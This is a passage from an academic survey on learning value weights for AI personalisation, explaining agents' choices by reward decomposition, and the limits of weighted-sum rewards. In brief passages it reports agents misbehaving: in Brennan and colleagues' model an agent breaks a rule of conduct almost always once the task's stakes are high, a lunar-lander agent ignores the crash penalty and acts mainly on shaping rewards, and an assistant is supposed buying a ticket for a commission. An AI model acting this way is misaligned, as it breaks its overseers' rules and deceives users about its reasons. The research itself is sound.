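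Simulated judges are a weak substitute for people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores from newly trained reward models had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses (1 would be perfect agreement), and the better language-model judges did about as well. Trained human raters also agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper concludes that the best judge of a response is the user it was written for.

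Barreto and colleagues studied how much it helps to adapt to each user when users disagree. They simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and predicted about 70 per cent of a new user's choices after ten answers. Adapting to each user had the largest advantage over a single reward model when the users' tastes differed most. When all users want the same thing, personal weights add parameters to estimate without any benefit.

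They also prove that collecting more answers from the same people cannot remove all the error, because those people may not represent everyone else. For a fixed number of answers, their bound on the error is lowest when each answer comes from a different person. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, by contrast, requires several people to judge the same pair of responses, and most existing datasets lack this overlap.

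Recent work tries to better estimate a user's weights from a few answers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns starting weights that need only a few adjustments to suit most users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and reporting no uncertainty. Borrowing information from other users can improve predictions, but after three or four answers the estimated weights may reflect those users more than the person. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) therefore includes a test with users who share no pattern of preferences, to check whether borrowing does harm.

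### Can latent components be named?

A weight on a latent component can't be read as a priority, because the component has no label identifying the value it measures. The ratio between two weights has no fixed meaning either, because other components could explain the same choices. In the earlier example, weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on comfort described the same driver as weights of 0.4 on safety and 0.6 on an equal blend of the two. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that changing the weights can undo any reversible mixing of the components. They penalize large weights to make training more stable, but the penalty is unrelated to what the components mean. Bose and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to 1. This reduces the number of possible descriptions, but both descriptions of the driver meet these conditions.

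Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each learned feature as a criterion that people use, but their experiment makes this doubtful. The simulated users had 13 criteria, yet the model handled differences in taste best when it learned 32 or more features, so the features cannot match the criteria one to one.

After training, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name their components. They first found the directions in which the component scores varied most. For each direction, they gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and asked what distinguished them. The resulting labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". The researchers could check these labels against the seven attributes they had used to create the simulated users, and the labels resembled some of them, including formality and length. Data from real people don't come with such a list. A stronger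 test would be to ask people which of two new responses is more formal and count how often the component's scores match their answers. This is the Madrid group's coherence measure, and a high match rate would support a latent component's label.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) finds reward components by identifying the main directions in which preferred responses differ from rejected ones, without knowing who made which choice. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first component matches the majority's preferences and others respond mainly to particular attributes. But a component that responds mainly to humour can also respond to other things.

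### Weights that change with the topic

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, argue that one set of weights per user is often wrong, even when the components have names. One person in their data preferred a recipe in numbered steps but study tips in prose. Their method chooses from 42 named attributes, such as "concise", "empathetic" and "principled". For each prompt that a user has already judged, it finds the three attributes that best explain the user's choice. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar earlier prompt and tells the language model to write with that prompt's three attributes.

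They compared this with Drift, a 2025 method that gives each user a fixed set of weights on named attributes. Drift therefore comes closest to a value system in the Madrid group's sense. On PRISM, it predicted 56 to 61 per cent of users' choices, depending on the language model, which was only 1 to 2 percentage points better than showing the model the user's past choices. The topic-dependent method predicted about 66 per cent. It also did better than a version that used the same attributes for every topic.

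These results rest on little data. Each PRISM test used ten users with about four test answers each, or about 40 answers in all. With so few answers, accuracy should vary by 7 or 8 points between samples of users by chance alone, but the paper reports a spread of about 1 point or less, which is hard to explain. The datasets also contain repeated prompts, and the researchers split them by answer rather than by prompt. The method may therefore sometimes have looked up the same prompt it was being tested on, which would not show that it adapts to new topics.

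*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) tests transfer more directly, with a method that does not use weighted sums. The method's win rate fell by about 6 points on unfamiliar subjects. This loss is reported as 48 per cent smaller than before, which implies an earlier loss of about 11.5 points. Topic changes are therefore a problem for personalisation in general.

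The recipe example also doesn't establish that the person's taste changed, because a steady preference for useful responses would explain the choice. The rejected response contained no recipe, only the remark that there are many good ones. A weighted sum can also account for context, because each component takes both the prompt and the response as input. A component for "laid out in a way that suits the request" could favour numbered steps for recipes and prose for advice while its weight stayed the same.

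Comparisons alone cannot show whether a component's weight or its scores change from one prompt to the next. Stretching the component's scale has the same effect as raising its weight, and people only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices are consistent with either change. Ratings of a component such as safety can distinguish the two if raters use the same scale for every prompt, because the scores are then fixed and only the weights can change. This doesn't work for latent components, which have no such ratings.

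## How can a value system explain what an agent does?

Suppose a route planner uses the driver's weights, (2, 1) for efficiency and sustainability, and recommends the highway. If the driver asks why, the totals of −5.4 for the highway and −5.6 for the city route explain little. Splitting the difference between them by value explains more. Compared with the city route, the highway loses 0.6 on weighted efficiency and gains 0.8 on weighted sustainability. These two *weighted contributions* add up to its lead of 0.2. The planner prefers the highway because the fuel it saves outweighs the extra time.

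This is a *contrastive* explanation, which gives the reasons for choosing one option over a particular alternative. The reasons can change with the alternative. If the alternative is a country road that scores −2.6 on efficiency and −1.0 on sustainability, the contributions become +1.0 and −0.2. The agent then chooses the highway because it is faster, even though it uses more fuel.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have changed the choice. The planner would have recommended the city route to a driver who gave efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. Different traffic, which a driver can check more easily than a weight, could also have changed the recommendation. The planner would have recommended the city route if a traffic jam had lowered the highway's efficiency score by more than 0.1, or if lighter traffic in the city had raised the city route's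 sustainability score by more than 0.2.

Contributions are also safer to report than weights because they don't depend on the unit used to measure each value. Changing the unit for fuel moves the fuel scores and their weight in opposite directions, so the highway's fuel advantage still contributes 0.8.

### Explaining one action in a sequence

When an agent acts step by step, the immediate reward for an action leaves out most of its consequences. Turning towards the highway may cost time now and save fuel for the next hour. Reinforcement learning agents often compare actions by their *Q-values*. An action's Q-value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. If the reward is a weighted sum, so is the Q-value:

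Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of value i the agent expects to collect. Splitting a Q-value like this is called *reward decomposition*. Earlier researchers used it to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. They subtract the second action's components from the first's and show the differences as a bar chart.

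With many values the chart becomes hard to read, so they also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Suppose one turn has these weighted contributions compared with another (the numbers are invented):

| Value | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Safety | +3.0 |
| Comfort | +2.0 |
| Sustainability | +0.5 |
| Efficiency | −3.2 |
| Cost | −0.3 |

The drawbacks add up to 3.5. The method adds up the advantages, from largest to smallest, until they exceed this total. Safety alone is not enough, but safety and comfort together give 5.0. To show why both are needed, the method then finds the fewest drawbacks that would outweigh safety alone, and lost efficiency is sufficient. The resulting explanation is that the turn's greater safety and comfort make up for the lost time, with sustainability and cost left out.

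All this requires each component to describe what the agent will actually do next. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that an existing algorithm, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), violates this condition because it learns each component as if it were the agent's only objective. On a road network, HRA would calculate the efficiency component as if the agent took the fastest roads from here on, and the sustainability component as if it took the most economical ones. Their sum could then represent a combination of speed and economy that no single route offers.

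The researchers saw the effect in a small grid world containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. An HRA agent standing next to the treasure kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its components predicted that taking the treasure would end the episode, while any other move would let the agent collect both the gold and the treasure later. They predicted the same at every step, so the agent never collected either. The researchers' own algorithm first works out which action the agent would take next, given all its rewards together, and then updates every component on that assumption. They prove that the components converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, and a neural network version came close to those values in the grid world.

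Decomposition also exposed a problem in an agent that performed well. The agent consistently landed safely in a simulated moon landing, but the penalty for crashing hardly influenced its decisions. It acted almost entirely on *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards that help an agent learn, in this case for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Anyone who only watched the landings would probably have assumed it was trying not to crash.

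A component gives the expected total for one value but not how that total is spread over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) instead divides an action's expected outcomes by time step. For a driver, this would separate a delay at the next junction from one an hour later.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings

Another line of work, on *belief-desire-intention agents* (programs that choose among plans using explicit beliefs and goals), starts from how people explain themselves. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people explain actions by desires, beliefs and *valuings*, which are positive or negative attitudes towards an action or its outcome. To include valuings, it uses a model from *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017),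 in which the agent selects plans based on a user's values.

In one example, an academic called Jo can get bad coffee from a kitchen, good coffee from a colleague's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. Each option has a condition, such as Jo having money or the colleague being in. To explain a trip to the shop, the program collects the condition that made the shop possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and Jo's preference for the shop over the options that remained. The explanation might be that Jo had money, the colleague was out, and Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. If Jo had already tried the office and failed, the explanation would include that too.

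The weighted sum represents only the driver's preference. If roadworks closed the highway, the driver would take the city route even though the weighted sum would still favour the highway. A planner explaining this choice therefore has to mention the closure as well as the driver's values.

Valuings can express trade-offs too. The program can explain that Jo, who cares most about quality, chose worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer. This explanation has the same form as the one for the highway. The weighted sum also shows how much closer the kitchen had to be for him to choose its coffee.

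### What people prefer and what they understand

Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of Jo's behaviour. The two that did best were one that combined valuings with beliefs and one that compared the chosen coffee with each alternative on quality or price. A vague statement that this was the best possible coffee came last in two of the three groups. The third group had seen Jo go to the shop, and in that case the statement was literally true.

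In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) used a different story, in which a phone assistant unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket. The odds that people would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high when it included a valuing, such as that the bus was fastest and that speed mattered most to the user. They were about 2.3 times as high when it included beliefs, and about 1.7 times as high when it included desires.

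These surveys show that people like explanations that mention values, but not that such explanations improve understanding. Respondents also had no way to check whether the assistant's account was true, so they would presumably have liked the same explanation just as much if the assistant had bought the ticket to earn a commission. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also measures preference and trust, comparing full and contrastive explanations for a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue system.

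Other studies test how well people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no training in AI watch an agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quarter of the map the agent would attack, then saw its choice. One group also saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, another saw maps of what it was paying attention to, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

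At the end, people who had seen the bars described the agent's reasoning significantly better than people who had not. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. The agent had learned to expect these penalties while it was still making random moves, some of which hit friendly units.

The explanations did not reliably improve predictions. Accuracy varied from one decision to the next and did not improve with experience. At three decisions, the control group did best and the people with both kinds of explanation did worst, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires both knowing which rewards matter to it and estimating how much of each reward every action will bring.

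Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked a question closer to the one about value weights in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Participants saw an agent in several situations and judged which of two rewards it prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them. In one study, 127 people judged simulated drivers that received different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. In the other, 159 people judged agents playing Pacman. Reward bars made participants' judgements more accurate in both studies.

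The table shows how often people judged one of the drivers correctly. This driver received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Someone guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time.

| What participants saw | Randomly sampled moments | Moments where the choice mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 18% | 26% |
| Still image with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

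People who saw the bars were wrong nearly half the time, even with the better selection of moments. They were generally more accurate than people who saw only videos, but no more confident or satisfied. Confidence and satisfaction are therefore poor measures of how much people have learned from an explanation.

The Pacman result is weaker evidence because participants who saw the bars had seen part of the evidence that defined the correct answer. Septon and colleagues determined each agent's priorities from its play and its Q-values, and the bars displayed those same Q-values. They used this method because the size of a reward in that game does not show what an agent prioritises. One agent mostly went after ordinary pills, worth 1 point each, over power pills, worth 5, because the maze contains so many more ordinary pills. Value weights may not show an agent's priorities either, since a value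 with a small weight can still decide most choices if the options differ greatly on it.

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA. An HRA agent chooses the action with the highest sum of components, so the bars correctly show what went into the choice, but they may not accurately predict the rewards the agent will later collect.

More recent studies support testing each kind of explanation separately. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to identify an agent's goal. With two methods that focus on the agent's next action, people answered correctly only 28.7 and 22.5 per cent of the time. With the second, which highlights the features that most influence the agent's neural network, they consistently mistook one goal for another. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations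 of why something did not happen listed the conditions the agents had failed to meet. The study found that its explanations, which did not refer to values, helped people predict what teams of agents would do.

In the studies by Anderson and Septon, the researchers wrote the rewards themselves, so the studies show what people can learn from an accurate list of an agent's objectives. They don't test explanations based on weights inferred from a person's behaviour.

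### Fitting a choice and causing it

If a planner adds up weighted scores and picks the route with the highest total, those scores correctly explain its choice because they produced it. For example, a large enough change in the fuel score would have changed which route it picked.

The explanation is less certain for a neural network trained to earn a weighted sum of rewards. The sum describes what the training rewarded, but the network may not compute it when it acts. Suppose that highways always saved fuel on the training roads. The network may have learned just to take highways, and it might still take them where they waste fuel. *TREX* (2026) identifies distinct patterns in the behaviour of trained policies and measures how each pattern affects every objective. This can show that a habit saves fuel, but not that the network learned it for that reason.

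A weighted sum may reproduce every choice a person makes and still give the wrong reason for those choices. Suppose two drivers usually face the same fuel saving of 0.8 on the highway, while the delay varies with traffic. The first has weights of (2, 1), so this driver takes the highway whenever it loses less than 0.4 on efficiency. The second never thinks about fuel but dislikes city traffic, and has a rule to take the highway unless it loses 0.4 or more on efficiency. They make the same choice every day, so a learner would give them the same weights and explain both drivers' choices by fuel.

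If both drivers buy hybrid cars, the fuel saving halves to 0.4. The first driver will then accept a loss of at most 0.2 on efficiency, so at the usual loss of 0.3 this driver switches to the city route. The second driver stays on the highway. Changing only the supposed reason reveals a difference between the drivers that we could not have found by observing their ordinary journeys, however many we observed.

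Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want learned behaviour to be explainable by ethical principles, but they do not claim that people reason by weighted sums. These positions are compatible if the explanation is about the artificial agent. If a planner learns weights from the second driver and acts on them, it does choose the highway to save fuel, but it would be wrong to tell the driver that they chose it for that reason.

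In the Swiss train study, a single set of weights on named values failed to reproduce about a fifth of the passengers' choices. In those cases, the weighted sum was higher for the train the passenger rejected.

### Testing the weights

An explanation can also fail because the data allow several sets of weights. In the earlier example with two observed choices, the weight on efficiency could be anywhere from 6/11 to 8/11. Across that range, the highway's contributions vary as follows:

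| Weight on efficiency | Efficiency | Sustainability | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/11 | −0.16 | +0.36 | 0.20 |
| 8/11 | −0.22 | +0.22 | 0 |

The contrastive explanation holds throughout, since fuel always counts in favour of the highway and time against it. This is partly because value weights cannot be negative, so whether a value counts for or against an option depends only on the scores. But the counterfactual explanation is unreliable, because the driver might switch routes after caring only slightly more about time, or might have to care much more.

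With more values, even the list of reasons can be wrong. In Roadworld, where fuel and time were correlated, the learner gave a positive weight to sustainability for a driver who did not care about it. An explanation based on those weights would cite fuel savings as a reason, though they played no part in the driver's choices. A planner can guard against this by generating an explanation from each of many sets of weights that fit the data and reporting only the reasons that appear in all of them.

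A stricter test is to record what each remaining set of weights predicts in a new environment, such as the mountain region in the earlier example, and then observe the person. *CRED* (2026) combines environment design with counterfactual reasoning to select the comparisons it learns reward weights from. Its user study had 25 participants answer six queries for a tabletop task and six for a navigation task, and compared the learned rewards with known ones. Real drivers' weights are not known, so the test would have to rely on their choices in the new environment.

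### Testing the scores and their names

Correct weights do not help explain a choice if nobody can tell where the scores come from. "The highway is safer by 0.8" doesn't explain why it is safer, and the reason may be hidden inside a neural network. If the reward for a value is a weighted sum of known features, as in Roadworld, the planner can split the score again, for instance by road type. The scores from the Firefighters network can't be split this simply.

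*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains an opaque reward function by showing alternative trajectories and how the function scores them. Its method selects trajectories using a weighted sum of six quality criteria, and the paper suggests trying different weights to find which produce the most informative examples for a particular user. A researcher could test a safety function similarly, by changing one feature of a journey at a time, such as the speed limit, and asking experts whether the journey has become safer. If the function's score rises when the experts say safety has fallen, explanations that use the function are wrong for such journeys.

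The label can also mislead. In the train study, the "comfort" score probably included the effects of time and cost, so a passenger told "you chose this train for comfort" might have chosen it because it was fast or cheap. Even an accurate function can have a confusing name. Few people would guess that "proximity" in Firefighters means saving lives.

High coherence on the original comparisons would not reveal the problem with comfort, because the learner had exploited pairs that the definition left unranked. A better test would use new pairs, such as a slow direct train and a faster one with two changes, that separate comfort from its likely substitutes. People would judge which option is more comfortable without knowing the scores. If they pick the direct train and the function scores the faster one higher, the function is measuring something other than comfort.

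Researchers could test an explanation as a whole by showing it to one group of people and showing another group an explanation based on deliberately wrong weights. Both groups would then predict what the agent does in an unfamiliar environment. If the second group predicts just as well, the first group has learned nothing useful from the correct weights.

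## Which values and priorities can a weighted sum not express?

Splitting a choice into weighted contributions makes sense only if each value contributes separately, so that a gain in safety adds the same amount no matter how comfortable the journey is. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be true.

### When adding up is justified

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out the standard conditions for representing a person's preferences as a sum. The main one is *mutual preferential independence*, which means that how someone trades some values against each other does not depend on the levels of the remaining values. For example, a traveller who would pay ten francs to save 20 minutes on a comfortable train would also pay ten francs to save 20 minutes on an uncomfortable one. If a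 person has at least three values, and their preferences meet this condition and some technical ones such as continuity, then a sum with one term per value reproduces their ranking of the options. With only two values, the theorem requires a further condition on how trade-offs combine.

The terms in this sum may be nonlinear, so the first ten minutes saved can be worth more than the next ten. The Madrid group's model allows for this when it scores single options, because a learned alignment function can convert minutes into points nonlinearly. The model is more restricted when it scores trajectories, because each trajectory's score must be the sum of the rewards for its individual steps.

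John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem covers uncertain outcomes. It concerns groups of people, but one can read it with values in place of people. According to the summary in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the theorem applies when each individual has a utility function, the group has one too, and the group is indifferent between any two gambles that give each individual the same expected utility. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

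The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about gambles. Suppose one journey is certain to score 0.5 on both safety and comfort, and the alternative is a coin toss between a journey that scores 1 on safety and 0 on comfort and one that scores the reverse. The expected scores are equal, so the theorem requires indifference between the two options. Someone who wants neither value neglected would choose the certain journey and has no reason to accept the assumption.

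A weighted sum is also practical, because people can read its weights and standard algorithms can maximise it. These advantages may justify using one for someone whose preferences only roughly meet the conditions.

### An option that no weights select

Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two values. A person who wants neither value neglected picks the third. With weights w₁ and w₂, the totals are w₁, w₂ and 0.4(w₁ + w₂). The larger weight is at least half of the sum of the weights, so one of the extreme options always beats the balanced one.

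A weighted sum can select the balanced option if the scores are rescaled nonlinearly. If we replace every score by its square root, the balanced option becomes (0.63, 0.63), and equal weights give it 0.63 against 0.5 for the others. Changing the units is not enough, because it has the same effect as changing the weights. A learner that knows only how people rank the options on each value is free to rescale the scores nonlinearly. If the judges have also stated how large the differences are, as in the Madrid group's journal paper, the scale is fixed and no choice of weights selects the balanced option.

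### Dents in the Pareto front

No option in the example beats another on both values, so all three lie on the Pareto front. On a chart with one value on each axis, options with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the total means moving this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an option. It always ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1), because the balanced option lies below the straight line between those two points, in a concave region of the front. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours the solutions in such regions.

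If the balanced option scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, any w₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it, assuming the weights sum to 1. The person's priorities are the same in both cases, so whether weights can describe the choice depends on the options available.

An agent that is allowed to randomise can achieve average scores that no single option gives. Tossing a coin to choose between the two extreme options gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both values. By varying the probabilities, the agent can reach any average on the line between any two options. So if only averages matter, every Pareto-optimal combination of averages is best, or tied for best, under some weights.

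With equal weights, the coin toss and both extreme options tie at 0.5, so an agent that maximises the total might choose (1, 0) every time and always neglect the second value. A commuter who alternates between a safe route and a comfortable one balances the two values over a month, but each journey still neglects one of them completely. With a single decision, such as where to build a road, there may be no later chance to restore the balance.

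### Would another reward function do better?

Skalse and Abate consider rankings of policies that depend only on each policy's expected total on each value. They prove that if any single reward function on states and actions reproduces such a ranking, then some weighted sum of the value rewards does too. A designer therefore cannot express more of these rankings by replacing the weighted sum with another single reward function on the same states.

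The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, including bad ones. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank first, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function will rank it first. But the designer would need to know the right policy in advance. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward function has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

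### Strict priority

Some people want safety to come first and comfort to matter only when two options are equally safe. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single number cannot represent such a *lexicographic* ordering. This is true when scores vary continuously, but with a finite list of options, a large enough weight on safety can produce the ordering. Suppose any two options that differ in safety differ by at least 0.1, and no two differ in comfort by more than 5. Then safety has strict priority if its weight is more than 50 times the weight on comfort. If a third value ranks below comfort and the same limits apply to all three, the weight on safety must be more than 2,500 times the weight on the third value.

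The same idea works for policies. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar consider an agent with its own goal and an additional reward for ethical behaviour. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), their result is that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight on the ethical reward makes every optimal policy ethical. Combining the rewards in this way is called an *ethical embedding* (*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, 2025).

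This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that no weights reproduce strict priority except in trivial cases. Their proof concerns the full ranking of policies, while an ethical embedding only has to get the best policies right. The full ranking includes policies that randomise, and these can be less safe by an arbitrarily small amount. Whatever the weight on safety, a gain in comfort will outweigh a small enough loss of safety.

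A weight that is large enough for past choices may also be too small for new ones. With weights of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on comfort, a safety loss of 0.1 outweighs a comfort gain of 5. But if a new route is only 0.01 less safe and 5 points more comfortable, the system will take it. The driver's earlier choices show only that the ratio of the weights exceeds 50, so we can't tell from them whether the priority on safety is absolute or just very strong.

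### Minimum standards and rights

A passenger insists on a safety score of at least 6, and beyond that wants the fastest route:

| Route | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 9 | 1 |
| Main road | 6 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 5 | 9 |

The passenger takes the main road. Choosing it over the quiet road gives up 3 points of safety for 3 of speed, so safety can weigh no more than speed. Choosing it over the shortcut gives up 5 points of speed for 1 of safety, so safety must weigh at least five times as much as speed. No weights satisfy both conditions, even with only three routes.

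The designer can solve this by adding a value called "safe enough", which scores 1 for the first two routes and 0 for the shortcut. With a weight of 10 on this value, 1 on speed and 0 on the original safety score, the totals are 11, 14 and 9. The weights now work because the alignment function contains the threshold, but somebody has to know or learn that the threshold is 6.

A ban on speeding applies at each step of a trajectory, so the reward function can deduct a point for every violation. A limit on fuel for the whole journey is harder to express, because whether the next stretch breaks it depends on how much the car has already burned, which the state would have to record. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that enlarging the state in this way can turn a task with thresholds and priorities into one with a single objective, but warns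 that this increases complexity. In Roadworld, distinguishing 100 levels of fuel would turn 714 states into 71,400.

Weighted sums also have difficulty expressing rights. Suppose an agent loses a point for every promise it breaks. If breaking one promise today lets it keep two tomorrow, the sum is higher if it breaks the promise. Changing the weight doesn't help, because the same weight applies to all three promises. Someone who thinks the person promised something today has a right to it would keep that promise anyway.

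In a weighted sum, a large enough reward for breaking a rule can also outweigh the penalty. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. One of the paper's policies gives each objective a fixed weight and uses a logistic function to turn the difference in weighted scores into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does. In an invented example, obeying the rule is worth 10 points. If the task is worth 5, the agent breaks the rule less than 1 per cent of the time, but if the task is worth 15, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. Brennan and colleagues show that as the stakes rise, such an agent eventually almost always chooses the task, even in situations where people never reward that choice. A hard prohibition holds at any stakes, but experience cannot correct it if the rule is mistaken.

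### Options that nobody uses

Values such as freedom concern what a person could do as well as what they do. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be *able* to return to its starting point. A traveller who never wants to be stranded wants something similar, even if they don't plan to turn back.

A designer could list every stretch of road with no way back in a given road network and give each a negative reward, but the list would be out of date if a bridge closed. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward function exists for each environment, but no single one works in all of them, apart from trivial cases. This problem arises even for a person with only one value, because the alignment function for that value cannot express it reliably.

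### Values that depend on each other

A patient might think medical advice is useless unless it is both accurate and clear. If accuracy and clarity, in that order, are each scored 0 or 1, this patient ranks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) equally and (1, 1) above them. A weighted sum can rank (1, 0) equal to (0, 0) only if accuracy has a weight of zero, and (0, 1) equal to (0, 0) only if clarity does too. But with both weights at zero, (1, 1) also scores zero, so the sum cannot rank it above the others.

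Equal weights do put the best advice first. The errors appear when it isn't available, because the system will then pay for accurate advice that the patient can't follow. Adding a term for the combination solves the problem:

U = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + kA₁A₂

If w₁ and w₂ are zero and k is 1, only advice that is both accurate and clear gets a nonzero score. A negative k would suit values that partly substitute for each other, as two safety devices do when they guard against the same accident.

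If the options on a finite list all have different scores, enough interaction terms can reproduce any ranking of them. But the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of values. Ten values have 45 pairs, and 1,013 combinations of two or more. The weights also become harder to interpret, because how much a point of accuracy adds to the total now depends on the clarity score. Karanik and colleagues take the interactions from psychology instead of estimating each one. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the model combines the agent's own order of importance with a theory of how values interact, mainly Schwartz's. Its predictions therefore depend on whether that theory holds where the model is used.

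### Concern for the worst

Someone may judge an option by the value it serves worst. Skalse and Abate prove that no weights reproduce the resulting ranking of policies unless one value always has the lowest total. The best next step depends on the totals so far, as in the earlier example of a driver who judges journeys this way. A reward for the present state and action cannot take those totals into account.

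For a finite list of single options, a sum of curved scores can come close to ranking the options by their lowest score. This method replaces each score A with −exp(−kA), which penalizes low scores heavily, and adds the results. In the three-option example with k = 2, the balanced option gets −0.90 and the extremes get −1.14, so the balanced option wins. With k = 0.5, the curve bends too little and the extremes win. The larger k is, the more closely the sum follows the lowest score.

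Concern for the worst can also mean concern about bad luck. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 points with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the first, especially if the points measure safety. Economists model caution by applying a function such as the square root to each total before averaging, which gives 2.24 for the first policy and 1.66 for the second.

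Skalse and Abate prove that the curve cannot, in general, be built into the rewards for single steps. If a new reward function ranks all conceivable trajectories as the old one does, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the new totals are the old totals rescaled and shifted. A curve is possible in some environments, for instance where the whole history can be inferred from the state, but the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same rewards could produce different behaviour elsewhere.

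### Keeping the objectives separate

Vamplew and colleagues dispute the claim by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising a single reward is enough to account for intelligence. They argue that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry, whereas Silver and colleagues regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total reward has no basis for adapting.

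That second argument also supports the Madrid group's model, which keeps the value rewards separate and adds them only once it is clear whose weights to use. But the objection to linear combinations still applies to that model. Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that hunger and pain work on such different time scales that no single reward could combine them. This is less convincing, because a reward function could depend on how hungry or hurt the animal is.

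Skalse and Abate outline a method for non-linear priorities. If a smooth formula turns the expected totals into an overall score, a learner can adjust its policy in the direction that raises the score. The designer still has to choose the formula. The standard inverse methods also don't apply directly, because they infer a single reward function.

In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) assume only that people prefer an option that is better on every value, instead of choosing a formula. Their process computes the whole Pareto front, which can include policies in the dents, and lets an organisation such as a fire department pick the protocol it prefers. However, a front may contain a great many policies, and we cannot infer from the department's choice what it would want in a different environment.

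### Ordered values and hierarchies

Other methods use a ranking of the values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with linear programming to create an environment in which an agent learns to respect several moral values while pursuing its own objective. Its example is the car that the Madrid group later used in its tests, which behaves differently depending on how safety, achievement and comfort are ranked. A ranking is easier to state than exact weights, but it cannot express that a large gain in comfort would justify a small delay.

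*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) puts values into priority levels and compares plans one level at a time. One version counts how many values a plan satisfies at each level, so values on the same level can compensate for one another, but they all count equally.

If scores are precise, ties are rare, so strict priority gives lower-priority values almost no influence. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore allows a tolerance at each level. It keeps every policy that is nearly the best on the first value, then chooses among these by the second. Pairwise comparisons with a tolerance can form a cycle, though. Suppose three routes score 10, 9.5 and 9 on safety and 1, 2 and 3 on speed, and the tolerance is 0.5. The second route beats the first and the third beats the second, because each is faster and within the tolerance on safety. But the first beats the third,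 which is a full point less safe, so no overall score can reproduce all three comparisons.

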